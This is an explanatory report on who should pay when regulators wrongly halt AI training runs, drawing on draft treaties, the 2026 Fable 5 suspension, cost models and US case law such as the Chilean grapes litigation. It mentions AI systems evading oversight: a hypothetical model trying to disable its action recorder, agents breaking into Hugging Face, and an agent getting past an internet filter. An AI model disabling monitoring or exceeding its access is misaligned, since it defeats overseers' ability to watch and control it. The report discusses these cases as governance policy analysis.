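# Compensating AI developers for wrongly imposed provisional training pauses

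## What is a provisional training pause, and when is one wrongly imposed?

A provisional training pause is a temporary order to stop training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, based on preliminary evidence that the model may be dangerous, until a fuller review is done. A national regulator might issue the order, or an authority that several states create by agreement. No international agreement that grants this power is in force, and existing drafts leave open what happens if the review does not find the danger. By then the developer has lost time and money, and the loss must fall on the developer, the party that asked for the pause, or the authority that ordered it. Judges and officials have long stopped other activities on suspicion, so most of the evidence on who should pay comes from court orders, ship detentions, arms inspections, food scares and outbreaks of animal disease.

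In this report, the regime is the agreement and the authority under it that orders and reviews pauses. The requester is the state, company or person that asks for a pause or supplies the report it is based on. A pause is unconfirmed if its later review does not find the suspected danger. A pause is wrongful if it fails whatever legal test a compensation rule uses, so whether an unconfirmed pause is wrongful depends on the test.

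### Why anyone would stop a run halfway

To train a model, a company passes enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, while software changes the weights in small steps to improve the network's output. The first and longest stage, pretraining, gives the model its general abilities. Shorter stages afterwards, called post-training, shape how it behaves. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it uses. A frontier run is meant to produce a model that matches or surpasses the best existing models.

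According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies therefore run thousands of chips at once to train a single model, and an order to halt stops all of that work.

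One reason to halt training early is that nobody can tell from a half-trained model what the finished one will be able to do. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that a regime has only one activity to control during training, but once a dangerous model exists, the regime must also control every use of it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. If a regime waits for proof of danger, the dangerous model may already exist by the time the proof arrives.

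Evidence gathered in the middle of a training run will usually be weak, so a regulator relying on it may halt a safe run or let a dangerous one continue. With the same evidence, making either error rarer makes the other more common.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that a training run is dangerous, *C* the cost of halting a safe run, and *L* the harm from letting a dangerous one continue. Halting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the regime judges a missed danger to be four times as bad as a needless pause, it should halt once *p* passes 20 per cent. If it judges a missed danger to be ninety-nine times as bad, it should halt once *p* passes 1 per cent. If every alarm were just above that 1 per cent threshold, the regime would halt about ninety-nine safe runs for every dangerous one. The danger would go unconfirmed in each of those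 ninety-nine pauses, even though the regime had followed a sensible rule every time.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves things out. It assumes that a pause prevents the harm, but a pause only allows time for a review, which may miss the danger. Failing to confirm the danger does not prove that the run was safe. The calculation also treats *C* as falling only on the developer, although a halt may let a less careful rival catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in around six months. The main disagreement, however, is over the ratio of *L* to *C*. Scher and colleagues count human extinction among the possible harms and call even a 10 per cent chance of it unacceptable, so for them almost any credible alarm justifies a halt. Someone who expects the worst outcome to be a bad product launch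 will require a much higher probability of harm and will see most halts as mistakes.

### Three tests of a wrongful pause

A compensation rule has to specify which pauses call for payment, and lawyers have at least three tests for this. Under a procedural test, a pause is wrongful if the regime had no power to order it or skipped steps that its own rules require. Under a reasonableness test, a pause is wrongful if no careful authority could have ordered it on the evidence that the decision-makers had that day. Under an outcome test, a pause is wrongful if the later review did not find the danger, regardless of the procedure followed or the evidence available at the time.

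A hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a company is two months into a frontier run when a rival laboratory sends the regime test logs. According to the logs, an early copy of the model tried to switch off the program recording its actions in three of forty trials. The regime's rules require two officials to sign a pause order and give the developer a day to respond before the order is issued. The official on duty cannot reach a colleague, signs alone at midnight and halts the run. Seven weeks later, the reviewers discover that the rival's test software had instructed the model to free up memory, and that the recorder was the largest program running. They fix the software, repeat the test four hundred times and do not see the behaviour again.

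This pause was wrongly imposed under the procedural test, because one official signed where the rules called for two and the developer had no chance to reply. It was also wrongly imposed under the outcome test, since the review did not confirm the danger. It was not wrongly imposed under the reasonableness test, because logs of a model interfering with its own monitoring would worry any careful official, and nobody could have known about the faulty software that night.

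If both officials sign and the developer has its day to answer, the pause is wrongful only under the outcome test. If instead the rival sends only a rumour and no logs, two officials sign after hearing the developer, and reviewers then find that the model does evade monitoring, the pause fails only the reasonableness test. The officials followed the procedure and the danger was real, but a rumour did not justify halting the run. Few people would want to pay that developer, because a proper investigation would have stopped its run too.

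The test for whether a pause was wrongly imposed also determines who can sensibly be made to pay compensation. If the regime breached procedure, it is at fault. If the pause was based on unreasonable evidence, the fault may lie with the regime or with a requester that exaggerated or invented its report. If the pause was lawful and reasonable but the concern behind it was never confirmed, no one is at fault, so any compensation must be justified on grounds other than blame.

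All of the tests are harder to apply in practice than in the example. The evidence "then available" differs from person to person. The rival knew how it had built its test, the officials had only the logs, and the developer knew its model better than either. A halt that was reasonable on the first day may no longer be reasonable on the thirtieth, if the developer has answered every question and the reviewers have not yet read the answers. The outcome test needs a rule for a review that finds a different danger instead of the suspected one. If the developer repairs its model during the pause, a clean result at the end shows that the repaired run is safe, but not whether the original suspicion was correct.

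### The pause power in the draft treaties

The two fullest written versions of a power to pause training come from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants states to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is the agreement that Scher and colleagues set out in November 2025.

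Under Article IV of the book's draft, states ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³, and do not restrict runs below 10²². For runs in between, a state must report the run to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, before it begins, and give the agency the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend the period as often as it likes and states may appeal against excessive delay. During the run, the agency can monitor it and demand copies of the model. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it judges that training can safely proceed.

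Under the three tests, this clause gives a developer very little basis for showing that a pause was wrongly imposed. The only standard of evidence is "worrisome", so a decision to pause would have to be absurd to count as unreasonable. The power covers a class of runs, so the agency could halt one company's training because of something inspectors saw in another company's model. The order also has no end date, whereas when the agency's Director-General tightens the size limits in an emergency, the change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's Executive Council approves it. A pause lasts until the agency is satisfied, so the developer has to show safety, and no one has to decide whether the first suspicion was right.

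The draft treaty provides for review of a harsher measure but has no equivalent review for pauses. Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb computing sites that credible evidence links to forbidden development, and the Executive Council must then judge whether each action was necessary and proportionate. A state that objects to a pause could raise a concern under the treaty's dispute procedure, but the steps in that procedure (acknowledgement within 36 hours, clarification within five days) assume a complaint against another state, and pause orders come from the agency. The developer has no standing in the procedure.

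Scher and colleagues keep the pause clause almost word for word but change the political arrangements around it. Their Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. Each can veto decisions of the technical body that would order pauses, so as written, either government could cancel one. Their version also requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before any training run above 10²² FLOP begins.

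Neither draft provides for a developer whose pause proves mistaken. None of the fifteen articles in the book's draft contains a compensation clause, and neither do the first fourteen articles of the version by Scher and colleagues. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues discuss payments to private parties in two other contexts. When discussing the gathering of chips into monitored sites, they note that the American government may take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. They also note that states could pay whistleblowers, but that others might see this as paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

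The size limits help explain the omission. The drafts ban frontier runs outright because they would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so the pause power covers only the mid-sized runs that remain lawful. A frontier developer would lose far more to the ban than to any pause, and Scher and colleagues openly accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A milder regime that allowed frontier runs but reserved the right to interrupt them would have to decide how to compensate developers for much larger losses. It could borrow the pause clause from these drafts, but they don't address compensation.

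### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No government is known to have halted a frontier training run on preliminary evidence. The closest real case involved models already on sale. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos model with added safeguards to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that on 10 June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for a government power to block dangerous ones. Two days later the government blocked models from his company.

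According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable and Mythos. The bar covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that evening. Its older models stayed available.

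The public record of the government's reasons is thin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter without specifics and says officials gave only verbal evidence that somebody had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and shared it with the government. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House did not immediately answer questions. In *AI #173*, the newsletter writer thezvi identified Amazon as the source of the report and relayed the officials' complaint that, when they telephoned Amodei, he did not take the matter seriously enough and argued against the shutdown they wanted. That account comes from one commentator writing within a week of the events. Relying on it is the most serious weakness in the record, because a rule that makes requesters pay would need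 to establish who the requester was.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was unimportant, though it did not deny that one existed. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal bypass. It described the reported technique as narrow and said the demonstration had found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other companies' public models, it argued, could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company warned that because no developer can yet prevent every such bypass, applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

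Others doubted that safety was the motive. Kahn recalls that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, and that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the directive was a legal campaign against one company or extreme caution about national security. Some observers had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. Albergotti argued that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had claimed, Fable 5 might be too, since no model's safeguards have ever held completely. If Mythos was less dangerous than that, Albergotti reasoned, Anthropic had helped to provoke an overreaction.

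Anthropic's staff flew to Washington and met officials on the following Monday. According to thezvi, the administration would let Fable 5 return once the company had fixed the bypass, which thezvi thought impossible without crippling the model's ability to write code. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic had made new commitments. In its statement on the day of the order, the company had apologised to its customers and asked for access to be restored, but it made no claim for money.

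The suspension ended in a negotiated agreement, which removed any prospect of settling whether it had been wrongly imposed. Anthropic objected to the procedure, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Whether export controls allowed such an order at all is a separate question, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* interpreted the directive as an escalation in their use. On reasonableness, the two sides disagreed about how much a narrow bypass shows. The outcome test seems the simplest but works worst here, because the report was true in the sense that the bypass worked, while the danger officials inferred from it was disputed. A negotiation about future conduct was poorly suited to resolving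 that dispute. If a compensation rule had applied, somebody would first have had to decide whether "confirmed" meant that the reported fact was true or that the feared danger was real.

The comparison with a training pause holds only in part. The directive stopped the use of finished models, so much of the harm fell on customers, whereas a model still in training has none. One government also issued it alone, with no standing body to review it. However, the directive affected more of the company's work than deployment. Albergotti pointed out that many people who build frontier models are foreign nationals, and that applying the same rule to every laboratory could make developing such models unprofitable or even illegal.

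### Amodei's proposal for a blocking power

Five months later, Amodei set out what a proper power might look like in the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" (30 November 2026), which proposes five principles for American legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could stop a model's release, as well as its training and use inside the company, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to society. They would have to follow a clear procedure. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the power in nearly the same terms, though it is a hostile commentary that regards the whole plan as a way to hobble Anthropic's competitors. The power would apply to particular models, as Amodei considers a general halt to AI development both impractical and undesirable.

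A further principle would let the authorities block training or release when a model reaches a set level of ability without the safety and security measures required at that level. For compensation, a pause on these grounds is easier to review than one based on a regulator's forecast of "unacceptable risk", which reviewers may dispute indefinitely. An auditor can check, for example, whether the developer has secured its weights to a published standard.

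Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Because that delay would apply to every such model, it would not imply an accusation or depend on a suspicion that might go unconfirmed. The regulator could extend the period, though, and extending it for one company on early evidence would effectively impose a provisional pause. Anthropic's own recent delay is different because the company chose it and bears the cost voluntarily. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment, and Amodei stressed that no safety incident prompted the decision.

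Mynavi News's account of the five principles does not mention compensation for a developer whom the authorities block by mistake. It does say that a company that followed every AI rule would still be liable for damage caused by its own negligence. A clear procedure would address the complaint that Anthropic made in June, but a regulator can follow such a procedure exactly and still halt a safe training run.

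## What does a pause cost a developer?

A developer that has to stop a safe training run suffers several kinds of loss, which lawyers call heads of loss. The idle machines are the easiest to price. Staff time and contract penalties are documented, though people will dispute how much of them the pause caused. Late revenue and lost ground against rivals could be worth far more than everything else, but estimating them requires guessing what would have happened without the pause.

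### Idle machines

Companies usually keep paying for the chips they train models on when a run stops. According to press reports quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 shows that it has promised Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's planned spending of at least $518 billion either cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use.

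An auditor could use the data centre's logs to find how many accelerators stood idle and for how long. The price of an idle hour is more open to dispute. Rent for an accelerator already covers its depreciation, its electricity and the owner's profit, so a developer that claims rent cannot also claim depreciation and electricity.

Compensation for a developer that owns its chips might be limited to depreciation, which comes to much less. At the roughly $31,000 that Scher and colleagues gave as the price of an Nvidia H100, a chip loses about 71 cents of value an hour if it lasts five years and $1.19 if it lasts three. Electricity adds little. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's reconstruction of the company's finances, describes a site in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour,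 that costs 11 cents an hour, and an idle chip uses less.

### Why the loss is smaller than the bill

During a run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. If the order gives the developer time to save one, the pause destroys almost no finished work. A sudden halt destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the software saves every three hours, a run on 100,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each would lose at most $750,000 of work. The loss becomes serious only if the regime deletes the saved model or the pause lasts so long that the developer would rather start again with better methods.

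The developer can also use the machines for other work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it runs its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more computing than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, only $2.4 billion of it to serve customers. A company in that position could sell much of the time that a halted run frees up, or use it for safety research and smaller experiments.

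There are limits to how much a developer can recover by putting the chips to other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a laboratory divides its chips, with each further unit of computing worth less to customers than the one before. A cluster wired for one enormous run may also be poorly suited to other work. And a developer that does not know whether a halt will last three days or three months cannot promise the chips to anyone. A regime that set a review date and kept to it would reduce the loss before anyone paid compensation.

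### A formula and a standard example

These points lead to a simple formula:

net loss = accelerators × hours × hourly price × (1 − share redeployed) + other proven losses

The example used here and in later sections assumes that a regime halts a training run on 100,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 720 hours. It also assumes that each accelerator costs $2.50 an hour, that the developer puts the accelerators to other work for 60 per cent of the time, and that the developer proves no other losses. The gross loss is 100,000 × 720 × $2.50, or $180 million. The other work offsets 60 per cent of that, so the net loss is $72 million.

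The share redeployed matters as much as the price. If the developer had found work for 90 per cent of the time, its net loss would have been $18 million, and if it had found none, it would have lost the whole $180 million. The developer also controls the records that prove this share. The formula also counts an hour of makeshift work the same as an hour of profitable work. If the replacement work was worth only half the hourly price, the 60 per cent should count as 30, and the net loss rises to $126 million.

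The $2.50 is an assumption, and it is hard to check because the largest contracts state a monthly sum for a whole site. Augment reports that Anthropic pays xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for the Memphis site, or at most about $7.80 per chip per hour. The true price is probably lower, because capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that the seller's prospectus records the same monthly sum for two clusters. Anthropic has since agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once further capacity arrives in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), but the hourly price can't be calculated without a chip count. At $7.80 an hour, the gross loss in the standard example would be about $562 million and the net loss about $225 million. The assumed $2.50 is less than a third of the $7.80 maximum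 and more than twice what an owner loses in depreciation.

### Staff, contracts and late revenue

A developer can use payroll records to calculate what the staff on a halted run cost. If 200 people work on the run and each costs the company $1 million a year, thirty days of their time costs about $16 million. The developer loses that full amount only if they do no other useful work during the pause, and engineers rarely sit idle. The parties would dispute how useful the other work was and whether anyone who resigned did so because of the pause.

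Contract penalties are the easiest of the remaining losses to measure, since the amount appears on an invoice. They include only payments to customers for late delivery, because the hourly price already covers payments to a cloud company for unused chips. A model still in training, unlike Fable 5, has few customers to compensate. An opponent could still ask whether the developer would have delivered on time without the pause, and whether the contract excused a delay caused by a government order.

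Delayed revenue can far exceed all of these costs. Anthropic said in the draft prospectus that new models drive customer usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. thezvi puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a late model reduced one month's revenue by 1.3 per cent, the shortfall would match the net loss in the standard example. The lost profit would be smaller, since Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing to serve customers, partner fees and marketing.

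The larger disagreement is over whether the revenue is delayed or lost, and both are plausible. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month after costs for a year. If the pause only moves that year back by a month, the developer loses just the interest on the delayed money. At 8.5 per cent a year, roughly where thezvi put the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, that is about $85 million. If instead a rival's release will end the model's useful life on the same date regardless of the pause, the developer loses a whole month of earnings, or $1 billion, which is about twelve times as much.

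### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Several companies halted their own training in 2026, and these cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of what a pause costs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its post-training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

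A broader halt followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, all other training and evaluation of its "most capable models", and any use of them with outside tools. The halt covered only those models, so the company could in principle move chips and people to its other models.

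Anthropic stopped less work. It delayed pretraining for one new model by at least six weeks, but that pretraining had not begun, so no run was interrupted. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also kept selling its products, and had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

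No dollar figure for any of these pauses appears to be public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors. Anthropic's accounts allow a crude upper limit. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's spending had probably risen by November, but most of this computing never stopped, so the true loss was surely much smaller.

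The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day it announced the delay is poor evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them.

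The same commentary points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November start date, and nobody outside will see when pretraining begins. Under any compensation rule, a developer claiming for a delay would have to prove when it would have started or finished without the pause, and its own plans would be the main evidence. The draft treaties would help a little by requiring states to report mid-sized runs before they begin.

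Voluntary pauses probably cost developers less than imposed ones would. A company that chooses when to pause can wait until a training run has finished, warn its customers and find other work for its chips. An imposed pause could come in the middle of its most expensive run of the year.

### The lost lead

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because, by his account, the American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing in November that the company had often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". These are a chief executive's own estimates,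 and he did not give a dollar figure.

The loss from falling behind rivals could be very large. Reuters reported that Anthropic might seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion. If a pause reduced the value of a $2 trillion company by 1 per cent, the loss would be $20 billion, nearly 280 times the net loss in the standard example. To prove such a loss, the developer would have to show how far ahead it was, how fast its rivals were catching up, and how much the lost lead was worth. Courts struggle to assess lost profits even in settled industries, and here the rivals hold the evidence of their own progress.

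In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how quickly a lead disappears. Gan assumes that each month a follower closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap through its own research and a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap by learning from the leader's work. When the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first and then more slowly, because less is left to learn. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops and research speeds stay constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*) / *d* months, where *u* = *dG* / *a*.

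In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a halted leader. About 81 per cent of its early progress comes from learning from the leader, and this source shrinks as the follower catches up. With the same lag and catch-up time, the simpler constant-speed equations give a rough estimate that the leader would lose 16 per cent of its advantage in a 30-day pause. If it then resumed its old speed, the gap would widen again because the follower would have less to learn from, and the leader would regain half of the lost ground in about five months. On these assumptions, a developer that claimed compensation as if the loss were permanent would be claiming too much.

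The answer changes sharply with the inputs. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it makes up the same six months in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Two American laboratories may resemble that case more than Gan's main case. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, and used them to infer the share of progress due to learning, which nobody has measured directly. Gan built the model for rival countries that halt for months or years, and calls the inputs a scenario, not estimates. A tribunal could use the model to see which facts matter, but not to set an award.

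Being overtaken may not be a lasting loss either. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits 36 months while the follower overtakes it. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, at about month 40, because its stock of chips has kept growing and it does research far faster. A developer could fairly object that it would have lost customers while it was behind, an effect that Gan's model does not include.

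The developer's loss also depends on the scope of the order. If the regime halts a whole class of runs, as the draft treaties would allow, rivals under the same order cannot use the time to catch up, and the developer can claim only for competitive position lost to laboratories that the order did not cover.

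## Who bears the loss when no compensation rule exists?

The developer bears the loss, unless it can win a claim under laws written for other purposes. It could argue that its government took its property, that officials acted carelessly or unlawfully, or that a state broke its promises to foreign investors. Campground owners, fruit growers and chemical companies have tried these arguments after officials stopped their business on suspicion. Most lost, and often no court decided whether the suspicion was correct.

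### Property claims in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, as when the army occupies a factory. A rule that restricts how owners use their property can also be a taking, but only if it goes "too far", a standard the Supreme Court set in 1922. Because owners do not have to show that anyone was at fault, a takings claim is the natural one for a developer whose pause was lawful and reasonable but unconfirmed.

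The leading case on temporary restrictions is *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). In 1978 a flood killed ten people and destroyed the buildings at a church's campground. The county then banned building in the flood zone while it studied the danger, and the church sued for the loss of its camp. California's courts were willing to consider striking down such a ban, but not to make the county pay for the time it had already been in force. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that rule by six votes to three. It held that if a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the whole period, even if it later withdraws the regulation.

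Chief Justice William Rehnquist, quoting an earlier case, wrote that the Constitution is "designed to bar Government from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should carry. That principle would help a wrongly paused developer argue for compensation. However, the justices only assumed that the ban took away all use of the camp. They left the California courts to decide whether it had, and whether a safety rule was exempt from the duty to pay.

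The church then lost in the California Court of Appeal, where Johnson (1989), in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles*, held that the ban had left the church some use of its land. Campers could still pitch tents and cook meals, and eight of the twenty-one acres lay outside the flood zone. Johnson also gave a separate reason, which matters more for AI, that a government may freeze an activity for a reasonable time while it finds out what is safe. The county had taken less than two years to finish its study and about six months more to pass a permanent rule. It had no duty to study the church's land before anyone else's, or to be less thorough so that it could finish sooner.

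In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, Justice John Paul Stevens (2002) held for a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court that a temporary ban on all use of land is not automatically a taking. An agency created by California and Nevada had halted building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a plan to stop runoff from clouding the water. Landowners argued that the agency owed them money for any total ban, however short.

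Stevens explained that a regulation is automatically a taking only if it permanently destroys the whole value of a property. Even a 95 per cent loss does not meet that standard. He rejected the owners' argument that the 32 months were a separate piece of property that the agency had taken completely, because every delay in issuing a building permit would then be a taking too. Their land would recover its value once the ban ended. If a regulation is not automatically a taking, a court weighs the circumstances, including the economic harm, the expectations on which the owner invested and the character of the government's action. This is the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case about a New York railway terminal.

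Rehnquist, now in dissent, pointed out that the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, because a court order and a new plan kept them from building after the 32 months ended. The Court had earlier treated a ban as permanent even though it lasted less than two years. He also argued that if the government had leased the land for the same period, nobody would doubt that it had to pay. His objection is especially strong for the open-ended pauses in the draft treaties. Stevens himself accepted that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

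The developer in the standard example would have a weak claim. Its 30-day pause takes up 1.6 per cent of a chip's five-year life. During the pause, it used its machines for other work 60 per cent of the time, and it still has the saved model. Because the pause leaves most of the property's value intact, the developer must rely on the *Penn Central* test, under which a court would compare the $72 million net loss with the value of the whole business. If the pause power already existed when the run began, the developer also invested knowing about it.

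Stevens thought a general ban less troubling because it carries less risk of singling anyone out. A pause order may name one company, which would help the developer's case. Even if the developer won, it would probably recover only part of its loss. The measure in *First English* was the value of the property's use during the ban, which resembles rent for idle machines and leaves out a lost lead over rivals.

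It would make little difference whether the pause was confirmed, because neither the Lake Tahoe decision nor the church's defeat depended on a later finding about the danger. None of the three tests of a wrongful pause therefore matches this body of law. A developer would have a stronger claim if the regime physically took its property. Stevens wrote that the government has a categorical duty to pay when it takes possession of property, even temporarily, so the developer could claim compensation if officials seized its idle chips to run their own experiments.

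### The Chilean grapes

A developer that blames careless officials faces a different obstacle because the US government is immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to them. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, it agreed to pay for its employees' negligence but kept its immunity for any "discretionary function". This covers decisions in which an official has a real choice that involves public policy, even if the official abuses that discretion.

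The closest case to a provisional pause began in March 1989, when an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that someone would inject cyanide into fruit bound for America. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held Chilean fruit for a weekend, found nothing and announced that it considered the call a hoax. An anonymous caller then said that the poisoning had already happened. The FDA doubled its inspections in Philadelphia, where an inspector found two grapes with puncture marks and a third with a slit.

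Technicians mashed both punctured grapes, and three tests indicated cyanide. A laboratory in Cincinnati could not confirm the result in the leftover liquid or in the third grape. Tests on other grapes from the crate and on its packaging also found none. On 13 March the FDA's commissioner nevertheless banned imports of all Chilean fruit and ordered the withdrawal and destruction of what was already on sale.

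In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's lawyers, Days, Hunger and colleagues (1995), say the FDA lifted the import ban on 17 March after finding no further evidence of tampering. The ban had lasted four days, and the growers and traders put their losses at more than $210 million, nearly three times the net loss in the standard example. Nobody could recover the money from the caller, who was anonymous.

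*Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*, an opinion piece critical of the agency, recounts that the Chileans first had to file 2,400 individual claims with the FDA, which took the full six months the law allowed and denied every one. They then sued, arguing that the technicians had been negligent in using up both punctured grapes, which left nothing for a second laboratory to check, and in not writing down their observations as they worked. They did not challenge the commissioner's decision, which was plainly discretionary.

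The growers' suit in *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America* failed by seven votes to six. Writing for the majority, Stapleton (1995) assumed that everything the growers alleged was true, but still held that they could not sue. He reasoned that the commissioner's order had caused the loss, rather than the test. To decide what the commissioner would have done with better data, a court would have to examine his reasoning in detail, which the immunity exists to prevent. Stapleton also treated the decision about when the evidence was good enough to act on as a policy choice. If officials feared unlimited liability, he wrote, their safest course would be to wait for more conclusive data, and the public would bear the risk.

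Judge Jane Roth replied for the dissenters that the laboratory work involved no policy judgment. Once the FDA chose to test the grapes, it had to test them competently, just as the Coast Guard must keep a lighthouse lit once it has built one. If the threat of liability made anyone more cautious, she argued, it would be the technicians, which would be good. But she suspected that the growers would struggle to prove that the testing, rather than the commissioner's decision, had caused their losses.

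The courts dismissed the case at the outset, so they never decided whether the grapes had contained cyanide. Not everyone agreed that the FDA had blundered. Arias, in *Analysis of FDA Action on Chilean Grapes in March*, cites a 1990 report by Congress's auditors titled "FDA's Actions on Chilean Fruit Based on Sound Evidence". The halt could therefore have been reasonable even if the suspected contamination was never confirmed.

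A developer halted because of a faulty test would be in much the same position as the growers. Under *Fisher Bros.*, the developer in the earlier hypothetical would probably lose even if government engineers, rather than a rival, had written the faulty test software, because an official still had to decide whether to halt the run. Immunity is stronger when the official's instructions are vaguer, so a standard as loose as the draft treaties' "worrisome" would protect the official well.

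The developer has a better argument if, as in that hypothetical, one official signed alone at midnight. In *Berkovitz*, a 1988 case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the immunity does not protect an official who breaks a specific mandatory rule, because the official has no discretion under such a rule. A rule that two officials must sign looks like one of these. But the developer would still have to show that the missing signature caused its loss. If the second official would have signed the next morning, the developer lost only a few hours because of the breach.

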